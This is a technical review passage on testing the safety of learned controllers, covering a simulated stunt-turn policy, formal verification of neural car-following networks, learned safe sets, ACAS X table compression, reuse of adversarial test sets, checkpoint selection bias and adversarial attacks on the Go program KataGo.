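Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested G-Maneuver, a learned policy for this turn. It produces a schedule of five phases, each with a fixed command and a condition for switching to the next. The two most important conditions are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the heading change at which it starts to counter-steer. G-Maneuver's developers tuned it on dry asphalt from one initial condition and reported a success rate of 90.11%.

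Chandra Shekar and colleagues used a hazard analysis to choose the test variables. For each physical limit, they asked how the maneuver could violate it, which measurement would reveal the violation, which control action would cause it, and which condition would make that action more likely. Tires, for example, can produce only as much force as friction allows, so road friction became a test variable. The analysis led to this grid:

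| Variable | Values | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain | Changes road friction, from 0.9 down to 0.6 |
| Wait after placing the car in the simulator | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | Changes how settled the car is |
| Reverse speed that triggers steering | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | Changes the schedule |
| Heading change that triggers counter-steering | 75°, 90°, 105° | Changes the schedule |
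| Time of day | Day, night | Check on the setup; should have no effect |
| Time simulated after the turn | 0, 5, 10 s | Check on the setup; should have no effect |

All 1,152 combinations of values were run once each in the driving simulator CARLA. A trial counted as complete if the car turned 180°, give or take 10°, while the controller was active. A complete trial was accepted if the car had also settled, meaning that over the last half second it rotated at no more than 20° per second and slid at an angle of no more than 15°.

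The policy completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7% of all trials), and 195 (16.9% of all trials) were accepted. The car turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30°, and too far in 271. The requirement to be settled removed only 20 trials, so the new conditions account for nearly all of the drop from 90.11%.

### How well a partial search did

With all 1,152 results in hand, Chandra Shekar and colleagues could replay a cheaper search and count what it missed. The search works in four stages:

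1. It tests every combination of the lowest and highest values, in each kind of weather (128 trials).
2. Where two tested points on the same line disagree, it tests the point halfway between them, until it has found where the outcome changes (60 trials).
3. It probes central values, in case something different happens in the interior (32 trials).
4. It tests every neighbour of each accepted point, until tested points surround all the accepted ones (411 trials).

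The search stopped after 631 trials, 55% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted points. A random selection of the same size would have found about 107. The 14 missed points formed two small, isolated clusters, both at a heading threshold of 75°. One contained 12 of the 96 points at 14 m/s, and the other contained 2 of the 96 at 18 m/s. The search tested 36 of the 96 points at 14 m/s, and none were accepted. A random choice of 36 would have missed all 12 accepted points only about 0.2% of the time, so the fixed search pattern was a bigger problem than the number of tests.

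The search mapped the accepted points well, but its raw score would have overstated the acceptance rate by a factor of 1.7. Of the points it tested, 29% were accepted, compared with 16.9% of the whole grid, because the last stage deliberately gathers points around successes. Assuming that every untested point fails gives a much closer estimate of 15.7%, but a tester would need the complete grid to know that this assumption was nearly right.

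One common coverage measure, the share of each variable's values that the tests include, did not reveal the missed islands. The search scored a perfect 1 because it had tried every value of every variable at least once, but it had never tried a reverse speed of 18 m/s together with a heading threshold of 90°.

The saving also depends on how often the policy fails. The last stage keeps expanding from accepted points, so if a policy passed 99% of a grid, the search would test almost all of it. The method suits a controller that works only in a few small zones, whereas developers hope to have one that works almost everywhere before deployment.

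### A score that picked the worst setting

The test software's own success score measured the heading change over the whole run, including the time after the controller handed back control. A run counted as a success if the error in that change was no more than 25° and the simulator reported no collision.

Under this score, 156 trials (13.5%) passed, compared with 16.9% under the stricter test. Only 80 trials passed both. Of the other 76 that passed under this score, 64 had not completed the turn under control and 12 had completed it without settling. Another 115 trials passed the stricter test but failed under this score, 73 of them solely because of collision reports triggered while the simulator was resetting the scene. These two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so the totals agreed much better than the individual results did.

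The score was even worse for choosing a setting. The highest-scoring combination, a reverse speed of 18 m/s and a heading threshold of 105°, had a scored success rate of 54.2%, but its true acceptance rate was zero because no trial completed the turn. The car typically stopped turning at 158° and coasted the rest of the way after the controller had finished.

### What the drop from 90% shows

Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that a policy can be highly reliable in its training conditions but fail when conditions on the road vary. Their results partly support this, but the size of the drop in reliability depends heavily on which conditions they included in the test grid.

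The two thresholds are part of the schedule that the policy normally sets, so changing them changes the policy π rather than the starting condition θ. The grid therefore tests 12 versions of the policy, most of which its developers never chose, on the same 96 combinations of the other variables. Time of day and the time simulated afterwards had almost no effect, so those 96 combinations are effectively 16 physical conditions, each run six times.

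Reverse speed made a large difference:

| Reverse speed that triggers steering | Accepted, out of 288 | Heading thresholds with any accepted trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 42 | 75° |
| 10 m/s | 139 | 75°, 90° and 105° |
| 14 m/s | 12 | 75° |
| 18 m/s | 2 | 75° |

The shortest wait also deserves a closer look. No trial that began 0.5 s after the simulator placed the car was accepted, in any weather. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was probably still settling on its suspension. A real car may be unsettled by a bump, but nobody drops it onto the road half a second before a maneuver, so this quarter of the grid may partly measure an artefact of the simulator. Leaving it out, and then narrowing the thresholds, changes the result considerably:

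| Trials included | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 195 of 1,152 | 16.9% |
| Without the 0.5 s wait | 195 of 864 | 22.6% |
| Also limited to 10 m/s | 139 of 216 | 64.4% |
| Also limited to the best heading threshold | 54 of 72 | 75.0% |

Only 4.9% of fog trials were accepted, compared with 22.6% of rain trials, although the simulated road was more slippery in rain. The car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the fog trials began, so the low acceptance rate may have little to do with fog. Only 14 fog trials were accepted. Even if all 14 used the best combination of thresholds, that combination succeeded in at least 40 of its 54 trials that had neither fog nor the shortest wait. Its success rate in those trials was therefore between 74% and 100%, which includes the original 90.11%.

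Picking the best of 12 combinations after seeing the results favors the policy. But the comparison shows that most of the drop could come from thresholds the policy might never select, an initial state that may be artificial, and a flaw in the fog trials. The results are still good evidence that the maneuver is sensitive to its switching points and initial state, which tests at a single operating point could not have revealed.

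The 16.9% is also not an estimate of how often the policy would succeed on the road. The grid weights every combination equally, so fog counts as much as clear weather and a 0.5 s wait counts as much as a 6.5 s one. An estimate for the road would need exposure weights and the thresholds the policy actually uses.

### Two turns with a real car

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then used the simulated results to choose where a real test would be reasonably safe. An instrumented Mini Cooper S made two J-turns in an open parking lot at about 6 m/s. It turned 179.3° and 170.7°, both within the 10° tolerance, and stayed stable.

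| Measurement | First real turn | Second real turn | Average of accepted simulated turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rotation rate | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak body roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

The simulated car's heading change matched the real car's well, but its sideways acceleration and roll did not. It had far more sideways acceleration than the real car but rolled only about a tenth as much, even though harder cornering makes a real car roll more. In runs under G-Maneuver's development conditions, the simulated sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 g, more than any tire can produce on asphalt. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. Their finding that failed trials were more aggressive than accepted ones rests partly on these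 force and roll measurements, so it is less reliable than the heading results.

They also report that the sliding angle matched, peaking at 87.6° on the real car and about 85° in simulation. But the real car had no sensor for this angle, so they calculated it from the change in heading, assuming that the direction of travel stayed nearly constant. Under that assumption, any car that turns through 180° passes through a sliding angle of 90°, so the agreement adds little evidence beyond the match in heading.

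The claimed match in rotation rate, after adjusting for speed, is also doubtful. The real turns peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated development runs at 12.8 m/s. Dividing peak rotation rate by peak speed gives about 7 and 23 degrees per metre for the two real turns and 16 for the simulation. The simulated value lies between the two real values, but those differ by a factor of about three.

Two successes are also weak evidence of reliability. At 6 m/s, the best simulated setting had an acceptance rate of 43.8%, and a policy that succeeds that often would pass two independent trials 19% of the time. The tests show that the real car can complete the turn in this region, but not how often.

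### A network with no crashes and thousands of counterexamples

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) used formal verification to check neural networks that drive a car behind another in a single lane. Formal verification also covers the states between grid points. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

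They first proved which states are survivable even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can at any moment. If both cars brake at 5 m/s², a rear car at 30 m/s stops in 90 m and a front car at 20 m/s stops in 40 m, so the rear car needs a gap of more than 50 m plus one car length. From any state that meets this condition, a controller that brakes in time can avoid a collision on a trip of any length.

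They then derived a test for each action, which counts the action as safe if the car can still brake in time after the longest possible delay before its next decision. A second program searched the survivable states for any in which the network chose an unsafe action. It returned every region of such states with a representative state from each, and they started a simulation from each representative state.

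The first network drove flawlessly in its usual simulated traffic. When the car in front braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all started from states where a crash could be avoided. Cars in its training traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model and rarely made emergency stops, so the network had little chance to learn about them.

Prebet and colleagues trained a second network with more emergency braking and more starts in the survivable region. It had no crashes in 1,000 sampled runs with hard braking ahead, but the verification program found 11,059 regions in which the network could choose an unsafe action.

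| Result | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs with hard braking ahead | 996 | 0 |
| Regions with an unsafe action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from those regions, usual traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from those regions, hard braking ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Time to find the regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |

In 181 of the second network's crash cases in usual traffic and 40 with hard braking ahead, the simulated car crashed even when it made an emergency stop instead of following the network, although the proof implies that stopping should be safe. The simulator's coarse time step caused this. With a finer step, the emergency stop avoided the collision, but the network's own actions still led to a crash in almost all of these cases. Braking would thus have avoided nearly all of the 4,852 and 8,713 crashes. The second network is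 therefore unsafe in the worst case, even though it had completed 1,000 runs without a crash.

### How much those counterexamples matter

Thousands of regions may cover only a small part of the state space, because a verification program can divide one continuous failure region into many pieces. Prebet and colleagues do not report the regions' volume or how often a car would enter them.

None of the 1,000 starts led to a crash. If the starts were independent, the crash probability under that sampling method is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. The regions that lead to crashes could therefore be small, or they could be large but rarely reached by the sampling method. The second explanation is plausible because Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator's default starts cover only a small subset of the permitted ones. They also reduced the traffic density to get enough survivable starts for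 their tests.

The researchers proved that a crash could be avoided from the states where the network crashes, but not that the network would reach those states from an ordinary start. A network that always keeps a long gap might never get close enough for its bad decisions to cause a crash. On a real road, though, another car could cut in and immediately put it in such a state, which the single-lane model leaves out. Because the verification program describes each region of these states explicitly, a researcher could count how many states in recorded traffic fall inside the regions without running another simulation. That count would help estimate the risk from the counterexamples.

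The table also shows why counting counterexamples is a poor way to compare policies. The second network was far better in the sampled runs but produced more crashes from the regions found. The checks also used different conditions, with two cars for the first network, up to five for the second, and different assumed braking limits.

The proof also applies only to the model, and the first obstacle was a mismatch between the model and the simulator. The networks supplied with the original case study had a "brake" action that lowered the target speed by one step. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "braking" lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car still sped up. Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks that controlled acceleration directly before the proof could apply to them.

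They also used the proof to prevent crashes. A program checked each action of the first network and replaced any that it could not show to be safe. With this check, the network had no crashes in the test with hard braking ahead, where it had previously crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

### When a low false-safe rate misleads

The false-safe rate of a learned safe set is the share of starting states in the claimed set from which the policy fails. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) measured this rate in *VertexCBF* on 15 simulated systems with between 2 and 13 state variables. Derajić's dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, covers the same experiments in more detail.

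Derajić and colleagues split their test starts about evenly between the inside and outside of the claimed set, which puts more starts inside a small set than spreading them evenly over the state space would. The claimed set for the body of a four-legged robot filled only about 7% of the state space, so 10,000 evenly spread starts would put about 700 inside it, compared with about 5,000 under balanced sampling. Balancing does not distort the false-safe rate, which uses only the starts inside, but it would distort an error rate pooled over both halves, because the outside starts would count for too little.

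The new method's average false-safe rate was below 1.2% on every system. On seven systems with at most four variables, Derajić and colleagues could compare the claimed set with a nearly exact one from a grid solver. They measured overlap as the volume the two sets share divided by the total volume they cover. The new method's overlap was between 93% and 99.8%, so its low false-safe rates on these systems came with accurate sets.

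The comparison methods show that this is not always so. One trained the network only to satisfy the reachability equation, and another added example values from randomly sampled control sequences. The new method instead took its examples from a search over extreme control actions, such as full torque in either direction.

| System and source of examples | False-safe rate | Share of state space claimed safe and confirmed | Overlap with the solver's safe set |
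|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no examples | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum, random controls | 0% | 8% | 34% |
| Pendulum, extreme controls | 0% | 22% | 96% |
| Cart-pole, no examples | 88% | 6% | 65% |
| Cart-pole, random controls | Undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Cart-pole, extreme controls | 0.2% | 32% | 93% |

The two pendulum networks trained with examples have the same perfect false-safe rate, but one of them labels only about a third of the safe states as safe. The rate counts only the starts that the learned function labels safe, so a function can improve its rate by labelling fewer of them safe. If it labels none safe, the rate is undefined, as happened with random controls on the cart-pole and in four of the five pendulum training runs without examples. Derajić and colleagues therefore report the confirmed safe volume alongside the rate.

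The cart-pole result without examples shows the opposite problem, because a bad policy made the claimed set look much worse than it was. An overlap of 65% means that at least 65% of the claimed set is survivable according to the solver. The policy failed from 88% of the claimed set, so at least 53% of the set consists of survivable starts from which this policy failed. The false-safe rate therefore depends on both the claimed set and the policy. Feng and colleagues make a similar point in their work on neural reachability. They treat the rate as a measure of whether a learned safety function and its policy agree, and they compare methods by statistically certified safe volume.

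A poor policy can also have a low false-unsafe rate, which is the share of starts outside the claimed set from which the policy stays safe. For the four-legged robot's body, the policy trained without examples had a false-unsafe rate of 0% only because it failed almost everywhere, and its false-safe rate was 99.98%.

Even an accurate false-safe rate gives every part of the claimed safe set equal weight, although a robot spends more time in some parts than in others. Derajić and colleagues used their function in a safety filter, which changes another controller's commands only when necessary. In a test with pedestrians, the safety value stayed close to zero during encounters, so the robot was operating near the edge of its claimed set. If the 1.2% of failures are also near the edge, the robot will encounter them more often than the average suggests. The simulated tests also ran for a limited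 time and used the policy derived from the safety function instead of the filter that the robot runs.

An average can hide errors in rare environments. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that when one network covers many obstacle layouts, it may wrongly mark states as safe in rare ones. They try to bias the remaining errors towards caution.

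Formal verification can remove states wrongly classified as safe, but it can also remove most of the learned safe set. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) describes a robot arm whose learned safe set included hazardous joint positions before verification and excluded them afterwards. A standard network, adjusted to pass the same verification, often ended up with an empty safe set. The paper's network kept a usable set, though somewhat smaller than the true one.

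### Checking every entry in a table

In aircraft collision avoidance, researchers can check and correct every input. The ACAS X family of systems advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers compute the best advice for each situation beforehand and store it in tables, but the tables are too large for current aircraft computers. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GB of memory, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB. Neural networks can compress the tables, but the compression introduces some wrong entries.

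Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran the networks from two simplified, open-source versions of the system on every point in the tables and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In use, the software first looks for the current input in this list of corrections and runs the network only if the input is not there. They call the combination a Safety Net.

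| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Approximate number of corrections | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of networks and corrections together | 4.8 MB | 223 MB |

Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the network on the same complete table because they wanted it to memorize the table. Testing on the training data is acceptable here because there are no other grid points on which the network could fail. After the corrections, the system agrees with the table at every point.

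A random sample of 10,000 vertical inputs would have given a good estimate of the error rate, about 2.2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. But it would have found only about 220 of the 814,000 wrong entries, making it almost useless for repairs.

Even within the simplified system, the guarantee has two limits. First, "correct" means that the advice matches the table, so any mistake in the table or the model behind it remains. Second, the exhaustive check does not show whether the advice for a grid point is right for the actual positions that are rounded to it. The software rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. The horizontal grid has a spacing of 9° in bearing, so rounding can shift the other aircraft by up to 4.5°, which is about 1,000 feet sideways at a distance of 13,000 feet.

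Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net study that avoided this gap by verifying whole boxes of continuous inputs. It checked 304,000 boxes, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time until closest approach. The newer study covers more situations but checks only separate points.

The simplified versions also leave out much of what a certified system must handle. Both aircraft in the horizontal version always fly at 200 feet per second, while the full specification covers speeds from zero to about 1,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full horizontal grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each network instead of 53,792. If 40 networks were still wrong on 0.35% of points, the list would need about 168 million corrections. In a simple binary format they suggest, each correction takes 13 bytes, so the list would take more than 2 GB, about four times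 the flight computer's memory. Further compression could reduce that.

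## Reuse studies: whether a set still works for a new or retrained policy

A Safety Net's list of corrections fits only one group of networks. If the developers retrained a network, it would be wrong on different entries, and they would have to check every point again. Developers expect a curated test set to remain useful after retraining, so they run it on each new version of a policy and sometimes on other companies' policies.

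A reused test set can make a new policy look safer than it is, for two reasons. The new policy may handle the cases that were hard for the old one but fail on others that the set doesn't include. And once developers have trained policies on the set, or used it to choose between them, a good score may only show that the policy fits the set.

The first problem with reusing a test set is that a state can be a bug for one policy and not for another. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a bug as a state from which the policy under test is unsafe although another policy would be safe. It defines a fault as the decision that takes the system from a state where safety is still possible to one where it isn't. The fault may come long after the test starts. If a car turns a corner and accelerates into a wall 27 steps later, a retrained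 policy might take a different line out of the corner and never reach the state where the old policy made its mistake. Passing the original test would then be no evidence that the new policy had unlearned the mistake. A test that began just before the fault would check this directly.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used a policy's early failures to predict its later ones. The two tasks were driving a simulated car without hitting a wall and keeping a simulated humanoid standing. The final humanoid policy fell about once in 110,000 runs, after fewer than 300,000 runs of training, so a predictor trained on that policy's own failures would have needed far more runs than the training itself.

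Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on runs from earlier in training, when the policy failed more often. The network estimates the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To find a failure, they sampled a batch of starting conditions from their natural distribution, ran the final policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the policy failed. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find one failure, across five policies per task.

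| How the tester picks starts | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

The saving in time was smaller because the predictor also needs training. On the humanoid task, random search took 77 hours, while the guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, a 61-fold saving instead of 3,100-fold. On the driving task, the saving in time was 27-fold.

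They also tried replaying every start that had caused a failure in training, most recent first, which is the closest the study comes to reusing a fixed set of hard cases. On the humanoid task, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, far fewer than random search. But one of the five humanoid policies succeeded from all of its old failure starts and still failed from others. In driving, fewer than 20 of the old failure starts could occur in normal use, and the final policies passed them all.

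The predictor can also help estimate a failure probability by importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues draw starts in proportion to exposure times the square root of the predicted risk, then reweight the results. The square root minimizes the variance when the same start can lead to either success or failure. To get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time, they needed 750 driving runs instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000.

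Finally, they used the method to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid policy. After 500,000 random runs, 36 of the versions had not failed, so random testing could not rank them. The guided test quickly identified the weak versions and selected a policy more than three times as robust as the one random testing would be expected to pick.

### When weak versions mislead

The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the chance of failure is a product:

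chance of failure = (difficulty of the start) × (weakness of the policy)

Every version then ranks the starts in the same order, and testing a version that fails 100 times as often reveals that order 100 times as fast. The braking example comes close to this. On ice, a policy that brakes one second late is at fault when the starting gap is between 56.3 m and 71.3 m. After training cuts the delay to half a second, the policy is at fault only in the lower half of that range, where the weaker version also failed.

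But training can also create new faults. In the few-shot example, a network that otherwise braked promptly failed when it started with a gap between 80 m and 90 m. If earlier networks were safe at those gaps, a predictor trained only on those networks would rate the gaps as low-risk, and a search for the riskiest starts would never test them.

Testing guided by risk estimates can miss such faults too. Suppose the predictor gives 1% of starts a 25% chance of failure and all the others a chance of 1 in 10,000, but the final policy fails only in a different 0.1% of starts. A tester who relies on the predictor and stops after 750 runs has a 60% chance of missing those starts entirely, whereas 11,000 random runs would hit them about 11 times. This is mostly because the tester does fewer runs, since the sampling rule still draws those starts about two-thirds as often as they occur naturally.

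Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it finds several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It doesn't help if failures are too rare for the random tests to find.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, reuse a learned search for failures rather than a list of failures. In their driving task, an adversary controls a pedestrian and learns which movements lead to a collision with a car that has a blind spot. To represent a system that improves over time, they shrink the blind spot from 30° to 6° over ten versions, so each version still has some of its predecessor's failures. To represent systems that are equally competent but behave differently, they give 30 cars blind spots in different directions and select nine for which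 an attack learned on one car often works poorly on another.

Corso and Kochenderfer's method combines the old adversaries with a new one trained from scratch, and learns which to rely on in each situation. It can also transform an old adversary's view of the scene, so an attack on a blind spot to the left can be used against one to the right. Reusing adversaries this way could make the search faster and better, but continuing to train the old adversary often gave worse results than starting again. Because they picked the nine cars for their differences, the experiment can't show how often failures carry over between real systems.

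### Scenarios made for one driving system and replayed on others

*AdvSim* (2021) changes the paths of surrounding vehicles to disturb a particular driving system. It cross-tests four systems (IL, NMP, PLT and P3). The table gives the distance between each system's planned position five seconds ahead and the human driver's, so a larger number means a larger disturbance.

| System tested | Made against IL | Made against NMP | Made against PLT | Made against P3 |
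|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 10.77 | 8.41 | 8.00 | 8.37 |
| NMP | 10.52 | 13.24 | 9.91 | 10.76 |
| PLT | 5.20 | 5.21 | 7.32 | 5.23 |
| P3 | 5.15 | 5.11 | 5.19 | 6.63 |

Each system did worst on the scenarios made against it, by enough to change the rankings. P3 deviated least on the other three sets, but PLT beat it on P3's own set. IL beat NMP on every set except IL's own. So a developer who builds a set from the current policy's failures and then tests a replacement on it gives the replacement an advantage.

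*AdvDiffuser* (2024) found that attacks worked best on planners built like the one they were developed against. A rule-based planner, which had little in common with the neural ones, had the lowest collision rate.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report crash rates from a more recent test in *ScenePilot*. Their generator looks for scenarios that are physically survivable but make the tested system crash. They generated 100 left turns across traffic against CARLA's built-in Autopilot, replayed them on six other systems, and did the same with an older generator, KING. A separate experiment used left turns from their standard set-up, which generates scenarios against the controller SAC. SAC, PPO and TD3 are controllers named after the reinforcement learning algorithms that trained them, AIM-BEV and TransFuser are neural planners, and BehaviorAgent follows rules.

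| System tested | KING, made against Autopilot | ScenePilot, made against Autopilot | ScenePilot, made against SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 9% | 11% | |
| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% | |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% | |
| TD3 | 20% | 57% | 85% |
| BehaviorAgent | 77% | 77% | |
| SAC | 60% | 79% | 99% |
| PPO | 96% | 88% | 83% |

Ruan and colleagues emphasize the average crash rates across the seven systems, which were 49% for ScenePilot's Autopilot scenarios and 38% for KING's. ScenePilot's scenarios therefore remain dangerous for systems they were not made for. The two sets also rank the systems similarly, with 18 of the 21 pairs in the same order. In the other three pairs, the crash rates on ScenePilot's set differ by at most five percentage points, which could be chance with 100 cases.

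Changing the system that the scenarios were made against had a larger effect. Of the three reinforcement learning controllers, TD3 was the safest and PPO the worst on both Autopilot sets. On the SAC set, PPO was the safest by only two points, and SAC was the worst. A developer choosing one of the three would therefore pick TD3 or PPO depending on which system the scenarios were made against.

Some of the agreement between the Autopilot sets may also come from weak controllers rather than difficult scenarios. The reinforcement learning controllers receive only four numbers, one of which shows whether a vehicle is in front. None gives the position or speed of a car approaching from the side, so these controllers might crash often in ordinary left turns too. A set can separate such controllers from much better ones without being able to rank two good controllers.

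*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes an apparent reversal between two more similar planners. On 25 scenes without an adversary, the newer planner had a higher driving score than the older one, 84.65 to 80.49. With an adversary that cut in and braked, the newer planner scored lower, 53.96 to 67.29. But its at-fault collision rate was 26%, against 23% for the older planner, a difference of less than one scene in 25, so most of the reversal comes from other parts of the score. The newer planner also wasn't clearly better in ordinary driving, since each planner won three of six wider comparisons. And the two planners did not face identical scenarios, because the adversary reacted to each planner's driving.

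Reactive adversaries may be easier to reuse than recorded scenarios for the same reason. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* replaced the planner under test without retraining the adversary. By the paper's measure, a reference driver model could still attribute responsibility 87.8% of the time with one new planner and 86.0% with another.

Test cases can also be chosen without tailoring them to any policy. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, calculate cases from the vehicle's braking and acceleration. At a junction, for example, the crossing car travels at the speed limit and the car ahead is stationary, which is the worst combination that the vehicle could still handle safely according to the calculation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that each of the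 eight autopilots it tested failed in at least two types of scenario while switching from approaching cautiously to driving on. This kind of situation seems to be hard for very different designs, even if an exact scenario tailored to one design is not hard for the others. The paper also records failures in less critical cases, so a set of only the most critical ones would have missed some faults.

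### The best of 20 checkpoints

A policy looks less safe than it is when the test cases were picked because it failed them, and safer than it is when it was picked because it passed them. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally safe, and each has a 10% chance of failing any given hard case. A developer runs each on 50 cases and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Each checkpoint should fail 5 times on average, but the one the developer keeps will probably have failed fewer times by luck.

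If X is the number of failures for one checkpoint, the chance that all 20 have at least k failures is P(X ≥ k)^20. Adding these chances gives the expected minimum:

E[minimum] = Σ P(X ≥ k)^20, summed over k from 1 to 50
= 0.902 + 0.503 + 0.094 + 0.003 + … ≈ 1.5

The winner therefore has an average score of 3% failures, although its true rate is 10%.

| Failures by the best checkpoint | Chance |
|---|---|
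| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 or more | 0.3% |

On 50 fresh cases, the same checkpoint would fail about 5 times. A confidence limit calculated from the winning score is also wrong far too often. With one failure in 50, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 9.1%, which is below the true rate. The limit would fall below the true rate 3% of the time for a single checkpoint chosen in advance, but half the time for the best of 20.

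The calculation assumes that the checkpoints' results are independent, but neighboring checkpoints tested on the same cases tend to fail together, which reduces the bias. Choosing among 20 identical checkpoints would introduce none. If some checkpoints are safer than others, the one with the best score is likely to be among them, but its score still tends to be too favorable.

Training on the cases changes their value even more. In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues retrained SAC on generated scenarios and tested it on two held-out routes per scenario type. Its average crash rate fell from 85% to 7%, so some of what it learned carried over to new routes. It had no crashes in four of the eight scenario types, each with about 40 cases, so those cases could no longer distinguish it from a better controller.

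Crash rates also depended on which scenarios were used for retraining. Retraining on scenarios from a rival generator, ChatScene, gave an average crash rate of 13%. That controller still crashed in 55% of lane changes, compared with 12.5% for the one trained on ScenePilot's scenarios. With obstacles on a straight road, the ChatScene-trained controller crashed less often, in 5% of cases compared with 20%.

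### Select, freeze and test once

*Risk-Constrained MPPI Tuning with Update-Aware MA-ES Racing* (Kimiaei, Khalili-Amirabadi and Jalaeian-Farimani, 2026) sets out a protocol that prevents this bias. "Racing" here means comparing candidates over a growing number of trials until their order is clear enough. The candidates are versions of a robot navigation controller with six adjustable settings. Choosing between them raises the same statistical problem, even though the controller isn't a neural network.

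The protocol works as follows:

1. In each round of tuning, run all candidates on the same random scenarios, so that none gets an easier test. Draw new scenarios for the next round.
2. Run a shortlist on separate development scenarios and select one controller.
3. Freeze the controller, the definition of failure and the distribution of scenarios.
4. Run the frozen controller once on a fixed number of untouched scenarios. Accept it only if the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is no higher than the permitted failure probability.

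If the final scenarios are independent of everything that came before, a controller whose failure rate exceeds the permitted level passes at most 5% of the time. For a permitted failure rate of 1%, the final test needs at least 299 trials, all without failure.

The 5% chance of error applies to a single attempt. Suppose a team tests ten controllers in turn, each with a true failure rate just above 1%, and uses 299 fresh trials for each. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The team could plan for ten attempts by allowing each only a 0.5% chance of error, but each controller would then have to complete 528 trials without a failure.

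Reusing the same 299 trials is worse, because the team could patch each failing case until all 299 passed while the policy still failed in similar cases. The bound would no longer apply, because the controller would then depend on the test cases. Kimiaei and colleagues point out that even a valid result doesn't cover a change in the distribution of scenarios or the step from simulation to a real robot.

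### New attacks on a Go program

Experiments with the board game Go show that an opponent that searches for new cases can still beat a policy with a perfect record on old ones. In 2022, an opponent that lost to amateurs could beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. The opponent led KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the opponent captured it. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games.

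From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from hand-written positions based on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained new attackers against it, and also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence and a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move; with 64 or more, it plays at a superhuman level.

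| Defence | Losses to earlier attacks | Losses to new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | None to the original | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096 |
| More positions, including ones from those two new attacks, May 2024 version | | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% to the original, at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

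Most of the new attacks were variants of the cyclic one and would have been no harder for human players to counter. The attack that won 91% of games instead led KataGo to give away two stones in a way that later revived a group KataGo had already killed.

The defences gave some protection. The attack that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But each new attack in the first and third rows needed at most about a quarter of the computing power used to train its victim, and some needed about a twentieth.

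The original attack almost never worked on the vision transformer without changes, but training the attack further raised its win rate to 78%. The two networks shared a weakness, though few of the exact cases that exposed it in the original network worked on the vision transformer.

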